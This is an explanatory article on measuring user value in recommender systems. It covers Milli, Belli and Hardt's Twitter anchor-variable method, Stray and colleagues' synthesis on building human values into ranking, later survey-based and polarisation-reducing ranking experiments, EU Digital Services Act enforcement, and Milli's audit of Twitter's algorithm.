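# Smitha Milli and "Building Human Values into Recommender Systems"

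## 2020 to 2021: Milli's method for inferring value from behaviour on Twitter

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt (2020) proposed a way for a platform to estimate whether people value the items it recommends, and tried it on data from millions of Twitter users. Milli was an intern at Twitter at the time, and Hardt was a paid consultant to the company. The three posted the paper in August 2020, revised it in July 2021 and published it that year at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

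They worked on the ranking score, the number that sets the order in which a recommender system (software that selects items for each user) shows those items. Most large recommenders predict how likely a user is to click, like, reply and so on, multiply each prediction by a weight, and add up the results. The weights shape what the system promotes, and people usually pick them by hand. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), a later paper on the same problem, describes employees choosing weights using A/B tests (live trials that give different versions to random groups of users), surveys and their own judgement. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later linked the heavy weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity.

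Twitter faced the same choice with clicks, replies, retweets and favourites (its older name for likes). Designers had no good way to check whether a set of weights matched the "value" they had in mind, and even a correct set would become outdated. For instance, once Twitter made videos play automatically, a video view presumably became weaker evidence that the user had wanted to watch.

### Value as something to measure

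Milli and her co-authors turned to measurement theory, a set of social science methods for measuring quantities that can't be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which the Twitter study cites, gives the example of socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer it from things like income, education and occupation, and make assumptions about how these relate to it. In measurement theory, the unobservable quantity is called a construct, and the procedure that turns it into numbers is its operationalisation.

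Treating the two as the same thing causes problems. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care software that tried to identify the patients with the greatest care needs by predicting who would cost the most. Past costs reflect access to care as well as need, and Black patients had had less access. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black. Clicks are a proxy for value in roughly the way that cost is a proxy for need. The proxy matches what it stands for often enough to be useful, but they differ for reasons that a model trained on the proxy cannot detect.

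So the Twitter study makes value itself a variable. V equals 1 if the user values a given item and 0 if not. No log records V. What the logs do record is a set of behaviours, B, and one special behaviour, A, the anchor variable. The target is

P(V=1 | B, A),

the probability that the user values the item given everything they did with it. A designer could then train a recommender to favour items that score highly on this number, in place of a weighted sum of clicks and likes.

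To infer V from behaviours, the authors used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. A variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Once its parents are fixed, the diagram treats the variable as independent of everything else that comes before it.

Their network covers notifications that Twitter's machine-learning system selected, such as a message that several people had just liked someone's tweet. Users could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab. They could then favourite, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link or watch a video. Twitter also logged whether they lingered for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds and whether they went on to spend many active minutes in the app. They could press "See less often" in the tab, and they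 could opt out of phone notifications at any time. V has an arrow to every behaviour in the network except whether the user saw the notification in the tab, since people visit the tab for many reasons.

### The anchor variable

Many different hidden yes-or-no variables would fit the same record of clicks and replies equally well, so the record alone doesn't determine what V means. The anchor does, and on Twitter the anchor is the "See less often" button. Z stands for the anchor's parents other than V, which are the behaviours that make a user more or less likely to press the button whatever they think of the tweet. The method then needs three assumptions.

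- The designer knows what the anchor means. On Twitter, P(V=1 | A=1) = 0: nobody who presses "See less often" values the notification. For other anchors the figure can be a small number ε, or 1 − ε if the anchor is a sign of approval.
- The anchor responds to value. Among users with the same Z, valuing the item has to change the chance of pressing the button: P(A=1 | V=1, Z) ≠ P(A=1 | V=0, Z).
- The anchor has no arrows leading out of it. Once V and Z are fixed, pressing the button carries no further information about the other behaviours: A is independent of B given V and Z.

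The simplest case, with no Z, is enough to see why these pin down the target. Take B to be a favourite. The logs show how many notifications got a favourite together with the anchor, and how many got a favourite without it. The unknowns are how many favourited notifications the users valued and how many they did not. By the third assumption, for a = 0 and for a = 1,

P(B=1, A=a) = P(A=a | V=1) · P(B=1, V=1) + P(A=a | V=0) · P(B=1, V=0).

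This gives two equations in two unknowns, and the second assumption guarantees that they are different. The coefficients P(A=a | V) come from the first assumption, the overall share of valued items, and the observed frequency of the anchor.

As an invented example, suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value 500 of them. Users press "See less often" on 20 notifications, all from the 500 they do not value, which is a rate of 4%. Now suppose users favourited 100 notifications and also pressed "See less often" on one of those. If the 4% rate holds for favourited notifications too, one press implies that 1/0.04 = 25 of the 100 were unvalued. The other 75 were valued, so P(V=1 | favourite) = 0.75.

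If 6 of the 100 had also drawn a "See less often", the same sum would give 6/0.04 = 150 unvalued notifications out of 100, and an impossible probability of −0.5. Milli and her coauthors take such negative values as a sign that an independence assumption has failed. Here, the failed assumption is that opening an unvalued notification doesn't affect the chance of pressing "See less often". A user has to open a notification before favouriting the tweet, and someone who has opened it knows enough to dislike it. If users opened 100 of the 500 unvalued notifications, and pressed the button on 10 of those and on 10 of the 400 they left unopened, the rate would still be 4% overall but 10% among the opened ones. Six presses would then imply 6/0.10 = 60 unvalued notifications, and P(V=1 | favourite) would be 0.40. In the network, that correction is an arrow from opening to "See less often".

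### What the designer still has to supply

The method replaces a dozen hand-picked weights with fewer hand-picked assumptions. The designer chooses the anchor, decides what it means, and draws the network. The designer also sets the prior, which is the share of items users are assumed to value before anyone looks at their behaviour. Milli and her coauthors set it at 0.5 and argued that the choice matters little because it only rescales the results.

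That is fair if the purpose is to rank items, but less reassuring if the output is read as a probability. If users in the invented example had valued 900 of the 1,000 notifications, they would have pressed the button on 20 of the 100 they didn't value. Favourites with one press would then score 0.95 instead of 0.75, and those with six presses would score 0.70, which looks plausible even though the independence assumption would be just as false as before.

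Because the model has arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often", it also requires estimates of how often people click and open notifications that they value and notifications that they do not. The authors estimated these rates with what they call a heuristic, using one set of past notifications that Twitter had sent at random and another that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They also assumed that people who value a notification behave the same way in both sets, as do people who don't.

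Suppose (again with invented figures) that users open 10% of random notifications and 30% of chosen ones, and that they value half of the chosen ones. If random notifications have no value, users open unvalued notifications 10% of the time. They must then open valued ones 50% of the time, because half of 50 plus half of 10 is 30. Of every 30 opens, 25 are on valued notifications, so P(V=1 | open) = 0.83. The assumption that random notifications have no value is plainly too strong, since users will sometimes value one. If they valued one in ten, the same data would imply opening rates of 55% for valued notifications and 5% for unvalued ones, and the probability would rise to 0.92.

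Milli and her co-authors acknowledged a worse problem. An algorithm that Twitter had trained to get clicks will get more of them than chance would, for reasons that may have nothing to do with value, but the heuristic counts the whole difference as value.

### Three networks compared

Milli and her co-authors fitted the model to all user interactions with these notifications over three days, and compared three versions of the network. The simplest, naive Bayes, treats every behaviour as independent of the others once V is fixed. The second adds arrows for actions that require an earlier action, such as replying, which requires opening the notification first. The full network also has the arrows from click and open to "See less often". The table gives P(V=1) for a notification on which the user took each action, with negative results set to zero.

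| Action | Naive Bayes | Without the links to "See less often" | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Click (in the tab) | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open (from the home screen) | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Many active minutes | 0 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Video view | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Link click | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
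| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Naive Bayes gave negative values for eight of the thirteen actions. The value for a click was −1.194 before the authors set it to zero. By the arithmetic of the invented example, that figure means that users pressed "See less often" more than four times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general, so pressing the button reflected attention as well as dislike.

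The second network got rid of most of the negative numbers but still gave absurd answers. Clicking, opening, watching a video and lingering all lowered the probability that the user valued the notification below the prior of 0.5. The authors investigated and found the pattern described above. Users didn't have to click or open before pressing "See less often", but they tended to, probably to see what they were judging. With the two arrows added, every action except opting out raised the probability above 0.5. Favourites and retweets also ranked above video views and link clicks, as the authors had expected.

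The full network also captured a distinction that a weighted sum would miss. Many active minutes in the app were strong evidence of value when the user had opened the app from the notification (0.906), but weak evidence when the user had clicked on it in the tab (0.641, slightly below the figure for a click alone). Someone who clicks in the tab was already using Twitter, so the minutes that follow have little to do with the notification.

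### How good is the evidence?

Milli and her co-authors judged their measure against the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that three American professional associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition lists five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid: its content, the mental processes behind people's responses, its internal structure, its relations with other variables, and the consequences of using it. In the Twitter study, they tested only internal structure. The table shows that test, which checks whether the parts of the model relate to one another as they should in theory.

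The check against expectations is a real test, since two of the three networks failed it, but it is a lenient one. Milli and her co-authors added the decisive arrows after seeing that the results without them were unreasonable, then judged the improved network by the same expectations. The figures for clicks and opens are weaker still, because they come from comparing random notifications with chosen ones. They exceed 0.5 whenever the algorithm's choices draw more clicks and opens than random ones do, so an algorithm built to attract clicks would pass whether or not anybody valued what it sent. The results for replies, favourites and retweets are stronger evidence, because they depend on how often each occurred together with "See less often". The full network also gave one impossible value, −0.072 for opting out, which was rounded up to zero.

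Content validity depends on whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value. No model can capture it from clicks alone, so Milli and her coauthors concluded that platforms should give users better ways to say what they want. Twitter's notifications did have a button for explicit negative feedback, which many products lacked.

Mental processes are a bigger worry, because the method depends on why people press "See less often". Milli and her co-authors considered the favourite as an anchor but rejected it, since people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They did not check "See less often" in the same way by asking users about it. Someone might like a tweet but press the button because their phone was buzzing too much, and for that person P(V=1 | A=1) = 0 is false. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) lists the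 anchor method among several ways to infer what users value, but is more cautious about explicit feedback. In its model, both what people choose and how they rate it afterwards reflect a mix of an item's lasting worth and its immediate pull, though ratings lean further towards worth. On that view, an explicit button is a better anchor than a click would be, but assuming a probability of exactly zero is too strong.

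The obvious way to test the scores' relations with other variables is to show people notifications, ask whether they valued them, and see whether the model's scores predict the answers. The authors suggested this survey and a check that scores do not vary with the sex or race of a tweet's author, but they did neither. They also did not study consequences, which would have meant ranking notifications by V and watching whether more people complained or left.

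They also reported no results for engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time and other use of items), which is unusual for a paper on recommendation. They reasoned that if V is supposed to differ from engagement, a rise or fall in engagement cannot show whether V is right. This is a sound reason not to judge V by clicks, but it does not rule out a trial with survey answers as the outcome. Without such a trial, the study shows that the model is coherent but gives no evidence that users would be better off with it.

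Two further gaps, in reliability and external validity, fall outside the five headings. Jacobs and Wallach discuss reliability alongside validity. A reliable measure gives the same answer twice when nothing has changed, and they mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* presents regular re-estimation as an advantage, because the model can follow changes in how people use Twitter, but a single three-day sample can't show how much the estimates would vary without such changes. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines external validity for recommender metrics as whether a measure supports stable comparisons across different users, items and periods. Most Twitter users got less than one of these notifications a day, whereas people scroll through hundreds of items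 in a feed, so the network would need to be redrawn for a feed.

Such gaps matter more once a platform optimises for the metric. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on ranking designed to reduce division, warns that raising a metric which misses what people care about is useless at best and can be harmful. Its example is exposure diversity, a well-meant metric that turned out to be a poor measure of whether divides were closing.

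Later work has filled some of the gaps in the Twitter study, though for other platforms and models. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) treat behaviour on YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video feed, as noisy evidence of a hidden value. They infer how much a person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative, rather than a single yes-or-no variable. A separate part of the model accounts for what video length, session context and a user's general habits can predict, so that a long watch of a long video is not mistaken for enthusiasm. They also ran a live ranking trial, which the Twitter study lacked, and found that using the resulting score raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. This supports inferring value from many behaviours at once, but does not confirm or revise the specific figures for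 Twitter.

Milli, Pierson and Garg used a simpler anchor in their 2023 paper. They took Facebook's "love" reaction as the standard of value and scored each other reaction by how closely it correlated with "love" across roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They then re-ranked links from 2017 using weights based on these scores and on how hard each reaction is to predict. The top links contained less misinformation, as judged by outside fact-checkers, and came from better-quality sites than the top links under Facebook's own weights. Neither outcome was used to define value, so the result gives the method some support from other variables, though the anchor was different and the test didn't involve live users.

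The same paper describes methods like the Twitter one as intriguing but raises two reservations about replacing weights altogether. Simple weights are easier for a designer to interpret and adjust. The automated models also typically cannot account for publishers who change what they post in order to score well, a problem that the people setting the weights may handle better.

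## 2022 to 2024: measuring values and building them into ranking

When the Twitter study began, the platform had already made the hardest decision, which was to measure whether users valued a notification. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Jonathan Stray, Alon Halevy and colleagues asked how a company can turn a broad value, such as diversity or well-being, into software that serves it. They posted their synthesis of research and industry practice in 2022 and published it in a journal in June 2024. Milli was not one of the authors, who included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC and relied heavily on their own experience because platforms reveal little about how they make such changes.

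### From a value to a working system

"Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" gives the example of a news recommender whose designers want readers to understand several political perspectives. The company has already decided to give diversity more weight, and carrying out that decision takes seven steps.

1. Research unintended effects. The team studies earlier attempts to build tolerance by showing people opposing views, including the failures, and tests whether its own readers react against such material.
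2. Develop a metric. Human raters judge sets of articles by a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" The team then trains a model on their judgements so that it can score any list.
3. Compare designs. The team could put links to other viewpoints under each article, or change the ranking. The example assumes a change to the ranking.
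4. Build it. Many recommenders score items one at a time, but diversity is a property of a whole list, and lists take more computing power to score.
5. Test it and argue for it. The team tries the change on past data, then on a small group of users. If engagement drops, staff negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth the loss.
6. Set guardrails. The company limits how far any later change to the product may lower the diversity score.
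7. Monitor. The team watches the score for faults and drift, surveys readers, and checks whether they have in fact become more tolerant.

The plan assumes that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more will make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence on both points mixed. Steps two to six focus on raising and protecting the diversity score, and after the early user studies, nobody has to measure tolerance again until step seven. A team could therefore hit its diversity target long before finding out whether doing so made readers more tolerant.

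### Three sources of data

"Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" compares three sources of data for metrics. Behaviour, which includes the use of explicit buttons such as "See less often", is by far the most plentiful, and platforms collect it as people use them. It is also a biased guide to what people value. For example, older people may read more slowly, so a metric based on reading time will overstate how satisfied they are.

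Platforms can use surveys to ask users about a value directly. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time". But a platform can only interrupt people so often, and their answers depend on the wording, how they want to appear, and differences in how demographic groups respond to questions.

Human annotation means having people label items. Platforms usually pay raters to do this, though editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate each of its stories themselves for importance, public service value and lifespan. Labels are expensive, raters disagree, and some of the work may harm raters' mental health.

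Platforms can combine behavioural data, which covers far more users, with surveys, which ask people directly. They survey a small sample of users and store each answer with data on the user, the item and what the user did with it. They then train a model to predict the answers from that data. The model can estimate how any user would answer about any item, including the vast majority of users who never see a survey. Platforms include this estimate in the ranking score alongside predicted clicks and likes.

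Like Milli's method, this approach infers something that the logs don't record. Milli's method interpreted behaviour on Twitter using assumptions about one button, while this approach learns what behaviour means from people's answers, so the platform can keep checking its predictions against new answers. Stray and colleagues insist on that check because a predicted answer is only a proxy.

### Options for design

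The most direct way for a designer to use a metric is to add it to the ranking as a signal. Platforms already classify items by topic, but topics don't correspond neatly to values. A post about football, for example, might help friends arrange to watch a match together, or it might just give the score. Researchers have started to predict the experience a post will give someone, such as whether it will inspire them. The same predictions could make advertising more persuasive.

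Another option is to optimise for longer-term outcomes. Most recommenders account only for the user's immediate response. With reinforcement learning, a system can learn from the results of a whole sequence of recommendations. In one educational product, this led to faster learning and more completed courses than a fixed sequence of lessons. This approach is harder to use on a large platform, where users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change. A system optimised for long-term engagement might also learn to make its users more predictable.

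Platforms can also give people controls, but few people use them. Satisfaction with a control also isn't good evidence that it works. In one study that the synthesis cites, people were happier with a feed when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another, people could adjust the diversity of their news, but how diverse they thought it was had no relation to its actual diversity.

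All of these choices involve trade-offs between groups. Spotify, for example, gives less popular artists some exposure that they would not get if it ranked by popularity. One proposed method makes results slightly worse for users whom the system already serves well in order to make them much better for those it serves badly. Someone still has to decide whose interests count and how to measure them, and Stray and colleagues argue that no technique can make that decision neutral.

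### What the synthesis made of Milli's study

Stray and colleagues cite *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* three times. Two citations briefly support the general point that recommenders combine predictions of several user actions into one score. The third is a paragraph under "Optimizing Tradeoffs", a section on ways to set the weights in a ranking score. That paragraph correctly describes the central idea, that Milli, Belli and Hardt used rare presses of "See less often" to work out what more common actions mean, but it differs from the original paper in four ways.

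"Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" describes users viewing, sharing and liking tweets, but does not mention that the test covered only notifications. It also calls Milli, Belli and Hardt's network causal, which would mean that each arrow points from a cause to its effect. They noted that the network could be read this way but that they did not strictly need that reading.

A more serious omission is the method's other assumptions. The paragraph treats "See less often" as a "ground truth" signal and mentions that people must view a tweet before sharing it, but it leaves out the independence assumptions, the prior, and the rough estimates based on random notifications. A reader could conclude that a good anchor is enough, although the simpler networks in the Twitter study gave absurd results with the same anchor.

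Finally, the paragraph presents the method as a way to find weights. Its inventors proposed replacing linear weights with the probability of value, partly because it can treat the same action differently in different contexts, as it did with minutes spent in the app. You could still derive weights from their results, but without that advantage.

Stray and colleagues also explain how to judge a measure, including by checking whether it agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing. They do not apply this test to the Twitter method, which nobody had compared with users' own answers.

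### The 2024 workshop on signals beyond engagement

"Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" ends with eight open problems. Four concern what a platform can know or control: better measurements, controls that people want to use, long-term outcomes, and the causal effects of recommenders. Three concern cooperation: deciding on values with everyone affected, research between companies and universities, and policy-making across disciplines. The other problem is how to get feedback from sources other than behaviour. Stray and colleagues suggested predicting survey answers, and noted that companies already did this but had published almost no research on it.

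Milli and Stray worked on this gap together. With eight co-authors, they wrote up a one-day workshop in February 2024 as *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), and a journal version followed in 2025. The 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours discussing and refining 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted. The paper lists public evidence separately from what participants said, as does the table.

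| Subject | Public evidence | Participants' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement | In 2020 tests, near-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. | People with chronological feeds used the platforms less, and the gap lasted for months or years. |
| Quality signals | Facebook users whose ranking had fewer quality signals were more active after one month but less active after two years. | Many types of quality signal significantly increase long-term retention. |
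| Item-level surveys | Adding predicted "worth your time" answers to Facebook's ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. | Five of the seven platforms used survey prediction. One put the typical correlation with real answers at about 0.2. |
| Well-being and polarisation | Significant ranking changes typically moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. | Narrow aims are more achievable, such as reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers. |

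Retention here means people keep choosing to come back. A quality signal is a score an item gets regardless of who is looking at it, such as a score for being informative or for being spam. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, which outsiders can read, but they can't easily repeat the tests. Outsiders can't check the participants' reports at all, because the paper doesn't say which platform each one came from.

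The evidence on quality matters for step five of the synthesis's process. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues say tests to decide on a launch typically run for one or two weeks. A team that judged such a change by watch time over two weeks might well have dropped it.

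A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If half of all answers to a survey are "yes" and a model sorts items into a better half and a worse half, a correlation of 0.2 means people would say "yes" to 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. The model would often be wrong about a single post, but the difference could add up over a long feed. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

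The people who write survey questions can also manipulate them. Participants described trying different wordings to find one that matched a quality score they already had. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Staff would then be citing users' answers to support a decision they had already made.

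"Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" has some indirect evidence on Milli's choice of anchor, which assumes that pressing "See less often" always means the item had no value to the user. In 2022, Facebook used dismissals of posts and similar negative feedback to predict what people would dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. These results support using a negative button as a sign of low value, on average. But a 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to help their own account or a cause. Pressing "See less often" for that reason would break Milli's assumption.

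Small average effects on well-being can hide large effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills up with diet videos. These experiments also change individual users' feeds but not publishers' incentives, so they can't measure the effect of changing those incentives. Still, effects this small make it hard to tune a ranking by its effects on well-being, because a typical test would be too small to detect them.

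### Tests of survey-based ranking

Public research on survey prediction has since grown. The most detailed account is *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), by Li, He and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. The company's platform asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. It shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

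The survey answers were so few that they would have little effect in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey data its own small set of parameters, which training on behaviour cannot change. A further step trains the main ranking to place videos that people called satisfying above those they did not. In a seven-day trial in two parts of the platform, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both, and a seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.04%.

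This is the kind of public evidence on retention that the workshop paper lacked, but the gain is tiny and a week is too short to show whether it lasts. The researchers also used the same questionnaire to train the system and to judge it. They trusted the questionnaire mainly because satisfied people also watched and interacted more than usual. That is reassuring, but it is little evidence that the questionnaire works in the cases that motivated Milli's work, where people engage with things they do not value.

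A follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), describes a way to correct bias in satisfaction data and reports gains over Li and colleagues' system in another seven-day trial. The "user satisfaction metrics" it lists for that trial all measure behaviour: retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments.

Other researchers have let people arrange a whole feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had arranged for themselves with a feed ranked for engagement. The engagement feed resembled the participants' feeds less than it resembled feeds in random order, so for these users, ranking by engagement was a worse guide than random order to the news they said they wanted.

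How people are asked about their wishes also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. A structured manual method did no better than the baseline. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used each person's answers to a values survey as weights to re-rank posts from their own Twitter feed. In one experiment, 141 people tried to identify which of two feeds reflected a value they held strongly. This tests whether a value is visible in a feed, which is a weaker requirement than improving the user's life.

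### Tests of value-based ranking

Two field experiments tested rankings designed to reduce affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing political party. Both used browser extensions to rearrange people's real feeds, so the researchers did not need the platforms' cooperation. In both, a language model or similar classifier scored posts as people scrolled, in place of human annotators.

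*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. The researchers used a model to flag political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. On a 100-point scale, people whose feeds ranked these posts lower felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, while people who were shown more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers found no significant change in engagement, although they could not rule out a small one.

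Stray and Milli worked together again on a larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It ran for six months around the 2024 US election and assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings. Milli helped build one of the five, which replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

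Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. This effect was within the range the workshop paper had led people to expect, and detecting it took thousands of participants. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, so ranking this way would not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. The experiment found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking Milli worked on did not significantly reduce polarisation by itself, and it reduced time spent on X.

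Another of the five resembles the synthesis's example of a more diverse news recommender. It added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, up to 15% of the feed. Polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations, which gives some support to the assumption that more diverse news makes people more tolerant. But the designers mainly wanted to increase people's knowledge of the news, which did not improve. People's reported experiences also worsened by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray, Baker and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that negative news may have upset people or that the added posts may have displaced posts they cared about.

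## 2023 to 2026: audits, platform design and regulation

Stray and colleagues also argued that the laws governments were drafting for recommenders used words that don't correspond to anything an engineer could find in the system. Two of their three examples came from the European Commission's 2020 draft of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms.

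The draft required platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders. The drafters probably did not mean the millions or billions of learned numbers in a trained model, but a large recommender also has hundreds of interacting components whose settings engineers constantly adjust. Stray and colleagues thought most of these settings would be useless to users, auditors or regulators.

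The draft also required at least one option "not based on profiling". Under EU data protection law, profiling includes using a person's preferences and interests. A strict reading could rule out even Twitter's old chronological timeline, because it depended on whom the user followed. Stray and colleagues suggested requiring an option that uses only people's explicit choices and ignores signals such as clicks and watch time.

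Their other example was "amplification", which appeared in several proposed laws. A recommender that shows one post has to leave out another, so under many definitions it "amplifies" whatever it shows. A useful definition needs a baseline. One option is to divide a type of post's share of people's feeds by its share of all available posts. Suppose (with invented figures) that extreme posts make up 10% of all posts and 20% of what people see, a ratio of 2. If spammers then flood the platform until extreme posts are 40% of all posts and 30% of what people see, the ratio drops to 0.75, although people see more extreme posts than before. A chronological feed is a plausible baseline for Twitter, which was built around one, but it makes little sense for YouTube, Netflix or Spotify.

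### The recommender duties in the final law

The final DSA kept the provisions on main parameters and profiling. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed the relevant articles in *Better Feeds* (2025), a brief for EU policymakers. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their main parameters in plain language, including the "most significant" criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This is more specific than the draft that Stray and colleagues quoted, but the first round of DSA audits still found that platforms interpreted the definitions very differently. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer an option that does not use profiling.

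The Commission's main 2026 cases about recommenders have relied less on these two duties than on Articles 34 and 35, which require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. This avoids having to define a parameter, but requires the company to produce evidence about what its recommender does.

The shopping platform Temu failed to do that. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine its own service, including whether its recommender amplified illegal products. The Commission fined the company €200 million. It also issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over features it considers addictive, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly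 personalised recommendations.

In November 2026 the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time over "rabbit holes". According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to the system treating repeated viewing of weight-loss videos, for example, as a positive sign of interest. TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

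The Commission's objection is close to the concern behind Milli's 2020 study, that people may watch things they don't value. But the legal case is about harm, so a feed could match what users say they want and still fail a risk assessment, for instance if it showed diet videos to someone with an eating disorder who had asked for them.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025, arguing that people should be able to choose which timeline they see on a dominant app. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026), the group reports that it won twice and then spent months using Meta's platforms to check that the company was obeying the court's orders.

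### Milli's audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured amplification by comparing the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person with a baseline of the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

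Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who could take part up to four times. A browser extension collected the algorithm's tweets behind a screen so that participants would not see them before rating them. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order, without advertisements. For each tweet, they said which emotions the author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet changed their view of each side.

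The table shows the effect of the algorithm relative to the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
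| Hostility towards the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their in-group | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses, and all of these effects remained significant after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. They also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions and politics, which produced similar results. The algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease, reasoning that a platform would favour tweets that bring people back.

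Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. For political tweets, time spent therefore favored the algorithm, while stated preference favored the chronological feed. This supports the premise of Milli's earlier method, that engagement and value can differ, though it doesn't test the method itself. The overall result was more favorable to the algorithm, since people slightly preferred its tweets to the chronological ones.

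### Ranking by what users said they wanted

The researchers then simulated a third feed. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 if the person wanted more like them, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, and less hostility towards political out-groups.

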